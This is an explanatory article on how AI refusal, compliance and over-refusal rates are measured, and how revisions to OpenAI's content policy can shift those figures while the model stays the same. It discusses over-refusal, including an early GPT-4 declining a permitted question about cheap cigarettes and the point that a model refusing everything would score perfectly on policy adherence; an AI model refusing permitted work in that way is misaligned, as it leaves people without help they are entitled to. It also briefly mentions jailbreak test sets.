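# How changes in content policy affect AI refusal and compliance rates

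## What do compliance and refusal percentages count?

Companies that build AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse some requests. Each company decides what its models may and may not produce and sets this out in a content policy, which can be public or internal. It revises the policy as its models and their users change, so "disallowed content" means whatever the policy forbids at the time. When the company releases a model, it usually also publishes the percentage of requests for disallowed content that the model answered, or the percentage it refused.

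When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that it had cut the model's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content by 82% compared with GPT-3.5. Its product page shortened this to "82% less likely to respond" and added that the number came from internal evaluations. Both models are long obsolete, but the claim is still a useful example because OpenAI published enough about the test for outsiders to break the number into its components, and the figures of 2026 have the same components.

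### The test behind the 82%

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and *GPT-4 System Card* (a system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model) describe tests for categories of content that OpenAI's policy ruled out, including hate speech, self-harm advice and "illicit advice". For each category, OpenAI used prompts designed to draw out that content. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human analysts then determined whether a model's output contained it.

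OpenAI plotted an "incorrect behavior rate" for GPT-4 and two older models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, on prompts it called "challenging". It divided the prompts into two groups. Disallowed prompts asked for something the policy forbade, and the model was supposed to refuse them. OpenAI's example is a question about how to make a bomb. Sensitive prompts involved topics such as medical advice or self-harm, where the policy prescribed a certain kind of response. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 followed its policies on sensitive prompts 29% more often.

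OpenAI did not publish the prompts, the number of prompts or the exact rates. The chart's axis ends at 50%, and its bars have no figures on them. It is also unclear which of the two older models "GPT-3.5" refers to in the headline.

The missing rates matter most because 82% is a relative reduction, which could mean a fall from 40% to 7.2% or from 4% to 0.72%. Another result in the same launch material shows how different relative and absolute figures can look. OpenAI put GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on an internal test of factual accuracy at 40% in its announcement and at 19 percentage points in the technical report. If both figures describe the same test, readers can work out that GPT-3.5 scored in the high forties. For disallowed content, OpenAI gave only the relative figure.

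OpenAI found that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence snippets from the web, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. That relative drop of 89% is close to the headline number, but here OpenAI published both rates and the prompts are publicly available.

### The parts of a rate

Calculating a figure like the 82% requires a policy, a set of prompts, a model's responses, a grader to judge each response, and a division.

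The policy has to be much more specific than "nothing harmful". *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at OpenAI used two policies. The team uses the name "content policy" only for a taxonomy that defines which requests are unsafe, and a separate "behavior policy" assigns a type of response to each category. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is more tailored. If someone asks about methods of self-harm, for example, the model should acknowledge the person's distress and still decline. The remaining type, "comply", includes some requests that are very close to forbidden ones, such as a request to classify a hateful text rather than write one.

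OpenAI said in a footnote to the system card that anyone who calls content unwanted should specify what the word covers and who objects to the content. For the 82% figure, OpenAI defined harmful outputs by its own usage guidelines.

The denominator of these percentages depends on the content policy, because a request counts as a "disallowed prompt" only if the policy disallows what it asks for. Within those limits, the developer chooses which categories to test and how difficult to make the prompts. OpenAI chose areas it considered high-risk and areas where it was working on mitigations. That selection makes sense for steering training but is less suitable for a neutral survey.

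Prompt difficulty can also skew a comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Attacker models wrote these prompts under instructions to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI called the lower refusal rates of those earlier models "expected". Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the new model's training, so memorisation alone does not explain the new model's higher refusal rate. The size of the gain still depends partly on which models the prompts were written to defeat.

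The policy also shapes the responses, through training. During GPT-4's training, OpenAI used a copy of the model to classify responses according to a rubric written by people. The classes included a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as evasive or rambling), a response containing disallowed content, and a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing requests for harmful content and for not refusing requests known to be safe. One option in the rubric was a refusal that apologises in the first person singular, gives no reasons and never mentions OpenAI's policy. To teach the model where the boundary was, OpenAI also used its models to rewrite forbidden requests into nearly identical permitted ones, and trained GPT-4 to answer those.

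Training a model on a company's rules and then testing it on them is legitimate, but the score only measures how far the model has moved towards those rules. A model that had learned another company's rules might score worse without being any less careful.

The grader is the person or, usually, the language model that decides whether a response breaks the policy. These decisions determine the numerator of the percentage. Where the policy is vague, graders use their own judgment. Mu and colleagues report that some of their human annotators, when ranking responses to people who mentioned self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people outside the United States.

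Automated graders also make mistakes, and their accuracy varies by model. Mu and colleagues tested theirs on 518 hand-labelled responses, using simple yes-or-no questions such as whether a response contained an apology. The largest grader model averaged 93.6% accuracy, the next largest 74.8%, and the smallest 43.8%. Those graders were used in training rather than in published tests, and newer ones are presumably better. But a developer that replaces its grader between two launches has changed how it measures the rates, and an error of a few points is as large as many of the gaps between successive models.

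What remains is arithmetic. With N prompts, and a verdict v for each response that is 1 if the response shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it does not,

rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / N, where n = N.

Developers use the policy to select the N prompts, to define when the grader should set v to 1, and to train the model whose responses are graded. A developer can therefore change the rate by editing the policy, without changing the model.

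### One request, four rates

This procedure produces four rates, which writers often confuse. The *compliance rate* is the share of requests in a set that the model carries out. The *refusal rate* is the share that it declines. The *adherence rate* is the share of responses that the grader judges to stay within the content policy. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of legitimate requests that the model declines, meaning requests that are legitimate under the policy or in the judgment of the test's author.

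OpenAI published an example in 2023 that shows the difference between refusal and compliance. The request was "Where do I find cheap cigarettes?", which its policy allowed. An early version of GPT-4 declined, saying it could not help people obtain illegal or harmful products. A later version said it could not endorse smoking, then listed discount tobacco shops, duty-free shops and a few other options.

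| Rate | Early version (declines) | Later version (lists shops) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | Does not count | Counts |
| Refusal rate | Counts | Does not count |
| Adherence rate | Within policy | Within policy |
| Over-refusal | Counts | Does not count |

The adherence rate is the same for both versions. A refusal contains nothing forbidden, so a model that refused every request would have perfect adherence but be useless. Such a model would also get a perfect score on not_unsafe, the main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which checks only that the model did not produce disallowed output. In the Astra card, which calls the measure "safe completion rate", OpenAI therefore plotted the safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. The 2023 figure for sensitive prompts seems to have been broader than not_unsafe, since OpenAI illustrated it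 with the cigarette question, where the early refusal was the mistake.

The top two rows of the table also depend on different things than the bottom two. If OpenAI's policy had forbidden help with buying tobacco, the first version would still have refused and the second would still have complied, but the refusal would have been correct and the list of shops would have been a violation.

Mu and colleagues define compliance and refusal separately, so the refusal percentage is not simply the remainder after compliance. A response "complies" if it answers at least some part of the request, and it "refuses" if it states unambiguously that the model cannot comply. A response that turns down half of a request and answers the other half therefore counts as both, while one that changes the subject to pizza, one of their examples of a bad response, counts as neither.

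When the share of requests not refused is a fair approximation of the share answered, the same result can be reported in quite different ways. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On that assumption, the share answered fell from 41% to 8.5%. In the style of 2023, this would be reported as "79% less likely to respond", whereas the 2026 version lets the reader see the rates for both models.

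Developers use "compliance" in two senses, which can conflict. Mu and colleagues use it to mean doing what the user asks. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, it means following the company's list of desired behaviours. OpenAI scored a new version of GPT-5 as "92% compliant" in this sense on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, against 27% for the previous version. The matching entries in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 0.926 and 0.273, appear in a table of disallowed-content tests where higher is better. A reader who took "compliant" in the first sense would wrongly conclude that the new model had become far more willing to do whatever a distressed user asked. In the following chapters, "compliance" always means doing what the user asks, and "adherence" means following policy.

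### Difficult prompts and everyday use

When the prompts are deliberately hard, these percentages don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. The 27% and the 92% describe hand-picked conversations about a rare subject. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, both kinds of number exist. On the Production Benchmarks, test sets of difficult conversations modelled on real use, OpenAI gave Sol a not_unsafe score of 0.948 for sexual content, so about 5.2% of its responses broke the policy. For everyday ChatGPT conversations it forecast disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of the model's turns, a rate some seventy times lower. The two measures did not even agree on the direction of change. On the hard prompts Sol scored a hair better than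 GPT-5.5, which had 0.944, while the everyday forecast rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI counted that rise as statistically significant, though by a fairly lenient test. (Both numbers describe the model alone, without the filters that OpenAI puts around it in its products.)

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will produce disallowed content in everyday use, tested on OpenAI's releases. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, had the new model write the next response, and graded it. After the new model was released, they compared the forecast with what happened. In 13 cases, the real frequency of a type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations correctly predicted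 the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, while scores on difficult prompts did so in 7, about as well as guessing.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the method has sometimes been badly wrong. For one form of misbehaviour unrelated to disallowed content, the forecast was 21 times too low. Even so, there is little basis for treating a rise or fall on a hard test as evidence of a change in ordinary use.

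Whether the percentage from stress tests or from normal traffic matters more depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi does not much mind if a determined user can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as hateful output is rare in practice, and takes the same view of most categories. Williams and colleagues consider stress tests crucial for situations so rare in normal traffic that a random sample of conversations may contain no examples.

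Replaying ordinary conversations keeps the content policy from affecting which prompts are counted, since nobody picks them by what they ask for. The policy still affects which responses count as violations, because the graders label each one by OpenAI's categories. A looser rule on sexual content would therefore lower the 0.07% figure, just as a more cautious model would.

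## How can a rule change move the percentage if the model stays the same?

When a content policy is edited but the model stays the same, how much the model's score moves depends on how the model treats the requests that the edit reclassifies. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A company tests its model on 400 requests, all of which its policy disallows. The model answers 80 of them, so its compliance rate on disallowed requests is 20%. The company then revises the policy to permit 100 of the 400 requests, including 50 that the model had answered. The model had answered only 30 of the 300 requests that are still disallowed, so its compliance rate on disallowed requests is now 10%. In the style of OpenAI's 2023 announcement, the company could now call the model "50% less likely" to answer requests for disallowed content, even though it would answer exactly the same requests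 as before.

Now the company releases a new model. It answers 30 of the 300 requests that are still disallowed, just as the old one did, and 95 of the 100 that the company now permits.

| Requests | Old model answers | New model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that the new policy permits | 50 (50%) | 95 (95%) |
| 300 that both policies disallow | 30 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
| All 400, the test set under the old policy | 80 (20%) | 125 (31.25%) |
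| The 300 only, the test set under the new policy | 30 (10%) | 30 (10%) |

The two models tie at 10% under the new policy, but the new model is worse under the old policy, at 31.25% against 20%. A reader who compares the figures from each launch sees only the old model's 20% under the old policy and the new model's 10% under the new policy, and will probably credit the new model with an improvement.

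The 100 newly permitted requests may also affect the company's over-refusal rate. The old model declined 50 of them, which was correct under the old policy but is over-refusal under the new one. Suppose the company measures over-refusal on 400 legitimate requests, of which the old model declines 20, or 5%. If the company adds the 100 requests to that set, the old model declines 70 of 500, or 14%. The revision therefore nearly triples the old model's over-refusal rate, while halving its rate on disallowed requests.

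### When the rate falls and when it rises

Let *w* be the share of the old test set that stays disallowed, *a* the rate at which the model answers those requests, and *b* the rate at which it answers the requests that the company removes. Then

old rate = w·a + (1 − w)·b

new rate = a

change = −(1 − w)·(b − a)

In the example, the change is −0.25 × (0.50 − 0.10), or −10 percentage points. In general, removing a group of requests lowers the rate only if the model answered that group more often than the rest. If it answered both equally often, the rate stays the same, and if it answered the removed group less often, the rate goes up. For example, if the old model had answered 5 of the 100 removed requests and 75 of the other 300, its rate would still have been 20% under the old policy, but the new policy would have raised it to 25%.

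The effect of a looser policy therefore depends on which requests it newly permits. A company may permit something because its model has been doing it all along without visible harm. Taking those requests out of the test probably lowers the rate of compliance with prohibited requests. The company may also permit something because its model keeps refusing and users complain. Removing those requests can raise the rate and make the model look less careful.

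The formula also limits how many percentage points the rate can move. A revision that removes 2% of the test requests can't move it by more than 2 points. The relative change can be much larger. Suppose a model answers 25 of 1,000 disallowed requests, and the company then decides to permit 20 of those 25. The rate falls from 2.5% to about 0.5%, which the company could report as "80% less likely". Published rates are often low, so even a small edit to the policy can produce a large relative change.

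The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a company tightens its rules. Suppose the old model answers 80 of 400 disallowed requests, and the company bans another 100 instead of permitting any. The model answers 60 of these because the old rules permitted them. It now answers 140 of 500 disallowed requests, so its rate rises from 20% to 28%. The rate should rise in most such cases, because models answer most of what their developers permit. But if the model had already been declining 90 of the 100, the rate would have dropped to 18%.

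A single revision can do both. If the company permits the original 100 requests and bans the other 100, the unchanged model answers 90 of 400, or 22.5%.

### Dropping prompts or regrading them

The company could also keep all 400 prompts in the test, rather than removing the 100 newly permitted ones, and instruct the grader to accept answers to those 100. The old model then has 30 violations in 400 responses, a violation rate of 7.5% and an adherence rate of 92.5%. With the 100 prompts removed, the rates are 10% and 90%.

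With regrading, a looser policy can only lower the rate or leave it level, because it can turn violations into acceptable responses but not the reverse, and the denominator stays the same. A stricter policy can only raise the rate or leave it level. When the company drops prompts instead, the denominator changes too, and the direction depends on *a* and *b*, so the two methods can move the rate in opposite directions. For the model that answered 5 of the 100 and 75 of the 300, dropping the 100 prompts raises the rate from 20% to 25%, while regrading lowers it to 18.75%.

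The forecasts that Williams and colleagues made from replayed conversations work like the regrading case. If a test was built from prompts that were disallowed when the developer collected them, readers need to find out what the developer did with any that are now allowed.

### Splitting the change between two launches

At a typical launch the model and the policy have both changed, and it is natural to ask how much of the difference in the score comes from each. Write R(model, policy) for the rate that a model gets under a policy. The example, with the company dropping the 100 prompts, has four such rates:

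R(old model, old policy) = 20%

R(old model, new policy) = 10%

R(new model, old policy) = 31.25%

R(new model, new policy) = 10%

The published figures are the top one and the bottom one, and the change between them is −10 points. To split it, go from one to the other by way of a rate in the middle. If the policy changes before the model does, the middle rate is R(old model, new policy):

policy effect = R(old model, new policy) − R(old model, old policy) = 10 − 20 = −10

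behaviour effect = R(new model, new policy) − R(old model, new policy) = 10 − 10 = 0

If the model changes before the policy does, the middle rate is R(new model, old policy):

behaviour effect = R(new model, old policy) − R(old model, old policy) = 31.25 − 20 = +11.25

policy effect = R(new model, new policy) − R(new model, old policy) = 10 − 31.25 = −21.25

Each pair adds up to −10, and neither contains a mistake. By the first calculation, the model's behaviour contributed nothing to the change, but by the second, the model became considerably more willing to answer disallowed requests and the policy revision more than offset this.

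The order matters because the new model answers 45 more requests than the old one, all of them among the 100 that the revised policy permits. Under the old policy, those answers add 45 violations in 400 responses, or 11.25 percentage points. Under the new policy, they add none, because the requests are legitimate and the test doesn't include them. Similarly, permitting the 100 requests removes 50 violations by the old model but 95 by the new one.

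In symbols, the two calculations of the behaviour effect differ by

(1 − w)·(Δb − Δa),

where Δ stands for the new model's rate minus the old model's. Here that is 0.25 × (0.45 − 0), or 11.25 points. The order would make no difference if the new model's willingness had shifted equally in both groups. That is unlikely in practice, because a company that permits a kind of request will usually train its next model to answer it. The policy and the behaviour then change in the same place, which is where the two calculations come apart.

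The term "policy effect" is also too broad for what the formula measures, which is only the reclassification of requests. The company's new rules may well be why the new model answers 95 of the 100, since developers train their models on their policies, but the formula counts those extra answers as a change in behaviour. A developer may also replace its prompts and its grader between launches. Policy, model, prompts and grader can change in 24 different orders, each giving its own split of the total change in the percentage.

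### The same problem in death rates and wages

Demographers have long dealt with this problem. A population with many old people has a higher death rate than a young one, even if people of any given age die at the same rate in both. Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 paper "Components of a Difference between Two Rates" splits such a difference into a part due to the composition of the populations and a part due to the rates within each group. The method works for any overall rate that is a sum of group rates, each multiplied by the group's share. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* applies it to differences in breast cancer survival between Danish regions.

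In the invented example, requests take the place of people, and the policy determines the composition. Under the old policy the still-disallowed requests make up 75% of the test and the others 25%. Under the new policy the shares are 100% and 0%. Kitagawa avoided choosing an order by using averages. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate her formula, with the terms adapted to requests:

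policy effect = sum over groups of (change in share) × (average of the two models' rates)

behaviour effect = sum over groups of (change in rate) × (average of the two shares)

This gives a policy effect of 0.25 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.725, or −15.625 points, and a behaviour effect of 0 × 0.875 + 0.45 × 0.125, or +5.625 points. Each is exactly halfway between the results of the two orders.

Kitagawa also gave a three-component version, which measures both effects from the old starting point and reports the remainder as an interaction. In the example, the behaviour effect is then +11.25, the policy effect is −10 and the interaction is −11.25. This version shows that the two changes overlap, but an interaction is hard to explain to a reader who wants to know what the model did. The U.S. Census Bureau's 1993 manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* omits the interaction because results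 are easier to interpret without it.

Economists independently developed the same idea to study wage gaps. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, and Alan Blinder, in a separate paper that year, split the average wage gap between two groups into a part that reflects the workers' characteristics and a part that reflects how the labour market rewards those characteristics. Oaxaca interpreted the second part as an estimate of discrimination. Neither knew of Kitagawa's paper, and they used regression where she had used tables of rates. According to Oaxaca and Sierminska, the two methods give identical results if the outcome is a yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, the regression is ordinary linear regression and both methods use the same reference values. The example fits because a model either answers a request or doesn't, and each request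 belongs to one of two groups.

Oaxaca and Sierminska also point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the rates and shares, not individual records. A developer could therefore publish the split without revealing any prompts.

Economists who study wage gaps face the same problem of order when they choose a reference group. They can value the difference in characteristics between men and women at men's rates of pay or at women's, and the answers generally differ. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists the solutions that economists had proposed by 1988: either group's coefficients, the simple average of the two, an average weighted by group size, and coefficients from a regression on both groups together. In the example, a weighted average of the two orders can put the behaviour effect anywhere from 0 to +11.25 points.

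### The base period of a price index

Price statistics have the same difficulty, and people have argued about it there for longer. To measure inflation, a statistician fixes a basket of goods and compares what it costs in two periods. *The Early History of Price Index Research* (Diewert, 1993) traces the method to William Fleetwood, a bishop who in 1707 compared the cost of wheat, beer and cloth for an Oxford student in his own day and in 1460. But people don't buy the same things in both periods, so the statistician has to choose which period's basket to price. *Die Berechnung einer mittleren Waarenpreissteigerung* (Laspeyres, 1871) proposed using the quantities from the earlier period, and in 1874 Hermann Paasche proposed using those from the later one.

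For the example, let the rate at which a model answers a group of requests stand for a price, and the group's share of the test set for a quantity. Laspeyres's formula then compares the two models on the old policy's test set and gives 31.25 / 20 = 1.5625, so the new model is about 56% more likely to answer. Paasche's compares them on the new policy's test set and gives 10 / 10 = 1, so nothing has changed. The published rates have a ratio of 10 / 20 = 0.5, and whatever the behaviour index doesn't account for falls to the policy:

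0.5 = 1.5625 × 0.32 (old policy as base)

0.5 = 1 × 0.5 (new policy as base)

These are the same two splits as before, expressed as ratios. Economists also have an additive version. *Index Number Theory Using Differences Rather Than Ratios* (Diewert, 2005) follows a 1920s approach that splits a difference in value into a price part and a quantity part, as the percentage-point calculation did above.

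Laspeyres also proposed a test for price indices. If every price stays the same, the index must not change, even if people buy different quantities. Likewise, a measure of model behaviour should not change if the model stays the same, even if the requests differ. Both formulas pass this test. The "50% less likely" figure in the opening example fails because it compares an old rate on one set of requests with a new rate on another, which is like reporting a fall in spending as a fall in prices.

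Neither base is correct. In *Basic Index Number Theory*, Diewert (2020) calls the two price formulas "equally plausible" and recommends their geometric mean when a statistical agency needs a single number. The IMF's guide to consumer price indices justifies such an average on the grounds that the two baskets represent the two periods equally well. In the example, the geometric mean is 1.25, which leaves 0.4 for the policy.

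Diewert explains that Laspeyres's index normally comes out higher than Paasche's because quantities tend to fall for goods whose prices have risen most. Something similar happens when a company trains its new model to follow its new policy. Loosening the policy removes from the test the requests that the new model answers more often, while tightening it adds the requests that the new model answers less often.

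In the tightening example, the old model answered 60 of the 100 newly banned requests. Suppose a new model answers only 10 of them and treats the original 400 as the old model did. Under the old policy, both models score 20%. Under the new policy, the old model scores 28% and the new one 18%, an improvement of 10 points. As with the loosening, the new model compares better with the old one under the new policy. The published rates would be 20% at one launch and 18% at the next, an improvement of only 2 points.

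### Why an average can mislead

Averaging the two orders works badly when one shows the model improving and the other shows it getting worse. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, checked how often this happens with the economists' method. They formed 139 subsets of intensive care patient records and, in each, split the gap in hospital deaths between men and women into a part due to the patients' condition on admission and a remainder. With ordinary linear regression, switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, though only 2 reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a much more flexible pretrained model, they found 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

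In one subset, patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. A doctor would draw different lessons about this gap depending on the reference group. The patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to the gap when women were the reference group, but reduced it by 0.7 points when men were, and the researchers could not distinguish that reduction from zero.

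A small change to the invented example has the same effect. Suppose that the new model answers 24 of the 300 still-disallowed requests instead of 30, and again answers 95 of the 100 newly permitted ones. It now answers fewer of the requests the company still disallows and more of those it now permits, which is presumably what the company wanted. Its rate is 8% under the new policy, 2 points better than the old model's, and 29.75% under the old policy, 9.75 points worse. The average of the two behaviour effects is +3.875 points. Anyone who saw only that average would think the model had become somewhat less careful, and wouldn't know that it had improved on the 300 requests or what caused the increase.

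Quintero and colleagues recommend that researchers always report both directions, but the data needed to do so may be missing after a content policy change. In wage data, a researcher can usually observe men and women with similar characteristics. If a company drops the 100 newly permitted prompts from its test, however, it never finds out that the new model answers 95 of them, so it can't calculate the 31.25% or the split that depends on it. The other split requires the old model's rate on the remaining 300 requests, which the company can work out if it kept its old results. Outsiders who have only the 20% and the 10% can't calculate either split.

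## What has OpenAI changed in its content rules since 2024?

Outsiders can read much of the policy behind OpenAI's scores, though they can't recalculate the scores themselves. In May 2024 OpenAI issued the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It has revised the document several times since and publishes dated versions and a change log, so anyone can compare the old and new rules.

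The public Model Spec is less detailed than OpenAI's internal rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec leaves out some policy distinctions and is usually aimed zero to three months ahead of the company's current models. Sometimes, though, the model changes first. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 3 October 2025 that trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise and support users in distress, and new guidance in the Spec on the same subject on 27 October. The date of a new Spec version therefore doesn't reliably show when the models or the tests changed.

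These revisions matter most for refusal and compliance:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First draft, with six rules and ten default behaviours |
| February 2025 | New principle of "intellectual freedom"; one chapter now covers every reason for refusing |
| September 2025 | New top level of authority, called Root; partial help replaces the flat refusal as the usual way to decline |
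| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | More guidance on how models should relate to teenagers |
| October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; changes to some defaults |

### Rules and defaults

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, which determines who can override it. Neither users nor developers (companies or people who build applications on OpenAI's models) can override a hard rule. OpenAI uses "default" to mean what the model does unless someone asks for something else.

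The hard rules are at the top two levels, root and system. Root rules apply in every conversation. System rules also bind developers and users, but OpenAI can vary them for particular products or groups of users, such as an age group, by adding instructions to the conversation. Until September 2025, these two levels had the same authority.

Everything below them is a default. Developers can override the defaults at the Developer level, and users can override those at the User level if they ask explicitly. At the lowest level, Guideline, an implicit request is enough to override a default. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing.

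OpenAI's rule against abuse is a User-level default, which means a user's request can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast. The model should mock his height and hairline, and OpenAI labels a refusal as a violation. In another, a user only complains that a colleague types slowly, and OpenAI labels a sarcastic reply as a violation. The rules don't allow the model to give instructions for building a bomb, however the user words the request.

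Developers can also make a harmless request off limits. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives the example of a developer who sets the model up as a maths tutor for a ninth-grader and tells it not to give full solutions. When the student tells the model to ignore this and solve the problem, OpenAI's ideal response is a hint, whereas in an ordinary chat the model would solve the problem.

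When a model is deployed for one country, it may have to leave out information that the country's law forbids. OpenAI then requires the model to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

Graders therefore often can't tell from the prompt alone whether a response breaks the policy. They may also need to know the product, the developer's instructions, the user's age and the country. Two test sets with identical prompts can produce different adherence rates because their assumed settings differ.

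### Sexual content

OpenAI has changed its written rules on sexual content more than its models' default behavior. In 2024, one of its six rules prohibited the model from responding with NSFW ("not safe for work") content. OpenAI was already considering an exception, and The Hindu quoted its reasoning that developers and users should have flexibility as long as they comply with its usage policies.

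By October 2025 OpenAI had divided disallowed content into three groups:

- Prohibited content, which the model must never produce, even as a translation of something the user supplies. Only sexual content involving minors is in this group.
- Restricted content, such as dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data. The model must not generate it, even for educational purposes, but may translate, summarise or reformat what the user has pasted in.
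- Sensitive content, such as erotica and extreme gore. The model may produce it in a scientific, historical, journalistic, artistic or similar context.

One of OpenAI's sample requests is "Write me a steamy story about two people having sex in a train." In the approved response, the model says it can't write explicit sex, then tells a suggestive story without graphic detail. Under the flat rule of 2024, a model could reasonably have refused the whole request. The newer response counts as both a refusal and compliance by Mu and colleagues' definitions, so replacing a full refusal with it raises the compliance rate without changing the refusal rate.

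An explicit version of the story still violates OpenAI's rules. If a test consists mainly of requests for explicit erotica with no artistic or educational purpose, the revision changes the rule for few of its prompts, so a large change in the score would need another explanation.

The ban on erotica is a System rule, so OpenAI can lift it for some users and keep it for the rest. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI mentions requests from users and developers for a "grown-up mode" and says it is exploring how to offer erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, but not sexual deepfakes or revenge porn. A report on techyes about the February 2025 revision had already called this a notable change from the company's blanket restrictions.

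In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The December revision of the Spec was about teenagers instead. OpenAI's model release notes list no adult mode up to August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists none in its later entries, up to 24 November. These notes don't cover every change to ChatGPT, so OpenAI could have introduced one without it appearing there.

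If it does, an explicit version of the train story will be allowed only for verified adults. A model that declines to write it will be over-refusing if the user is a verified adult and following the policy otherwise.

### Political persuasion and hate

One of the 2024 defaults was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In OpenAI's example, a user claims that the Earth is flat. The model should first mention the scientific consensus, but if the user persists, it should reply that everyone is entitled to their beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade. OpenAI labelled firmly contradicting the user as the worse response. It specifically asked for feedback on this principle because of the risk of reinforcing misinformation.

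In February 2025 OpenAI added a chapter called "Seek the truth together" to its Model Spec. The chapter says models should still avoid pushing an agenda, but should be willing to explore any topic from any perspective and give critical feedback when appropriate. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) states that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model isn't causing significant harm.

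In an example from the October 2025 version, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. The model should give him the general case for the other candidate, and refusing is a violation. Under the 2024 default, a model could have declined more easily, though an explicit request to be persuaded might have overridden that default too.

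The model must not tailor persuasion to the user because, OpenAI explains, anyone could then obtain targeted propaganda by pretending to be the target. The same Root rule allows a persuasive speech for Candidate X but forbids a series of posts that stirs up anti-government feeling among young British adults by playing on their economic worries. None of the six rules of 2024 mentioned targeted persuasion. On paper, OpenAI became more permissive about political argument but stricter about aiming it at particular people.

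OpenAI's usage policies are separate from the Model Spec and apply to people rather than models. They prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. A campaign worker who asks ChatGPT for a speech in favour of Candidate X may therefore break the usage policies even though the response follows the Model Spec. A grader who looks only at the response would miss the violation.

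OpenAI's wording on hate became stricter. In 2024, the default was to encourage fairness and kindness and discourage hate. By October 2025, a Root rule banned hateful content directed at protected groups, and the User-level rule on abuse covered insults to everyone else. The change probably had little effect on whether models refused openly hateful requests, since OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 for hate speech in 2023.

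The examples are more useful for borderline requests. If a user asks for a Brooklyn roommate advertisement that says "no white people", the model should write the advertisement without that condition. If the condition is "no parents", the model should include it, and refusing is a violation. The model may also quote extremist propaganda to explain why it is harmful, as long as it identifies the quotation and criticises it, but using the same quotation without that context is a violation.

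OpenAI also loosened its policy on images in the same period. When it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it began to allow pictures of adult public figures and, in educational or neutral contexts, hateful symbols such as swastikas. Its earlier image tools had been built to refuse requests for pictures of named politicians, but such requests could now be allowed. Scores for text do not measure this change.

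### Unlawful activity

OpenAI has kept most of its earlier verdicts on requests about crime. Its 2024 rule was that the model should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. For example, the model should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but should help a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Both verdicts are unchanged in the October 2025 version. OpenAI accepts that a thief could pose as a shop owner, but it treats this as misuse by the person and may take action against their account.

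The larger change is in how the model should decline. In 2024, the ideal response to a user who wanted to shoplift was a bare "I can't help with that." In September 2025, OpenAI made safe completion the standard, so the model should help as far as the policy permits instead of choosing between full help and refusal.

For example, if a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline to help with the forgery and offer to explain how to appeal an insurance decision or find a patient advocate. Refusing without offering an alternative is now a violation. Even when a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, OpenAI's sample response declines to give instructions but offers to discuss general engineering steps from harmless fields such as robotics.

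OpenAI still recommends a bare refusal for some requests, such as when a user asks how to grow a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen into a larger quantity, because the request suggests malicious intent.

OpenAI also distinguishes information from instructions. The model may explain what methamphetamine is, what chemicals it contains and why it is dangerous, but must not give quantities, temperatures or reaction times. It should answer a question about "legal insider trading" rather than refuse because the phrase contains "insider trading". It should also translate for a tourist who wants to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it.

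These rules make the refusal rate harder to interpret. If a model used to decline the forgery request in one sentence and now declines it in two paragraphs with advice on appeals, it gives no more forbidden help than before. But its measured refusal rate may fall if graders look for a short apology, and its measured compliance rate may rise if they count any useful answer as compliance.

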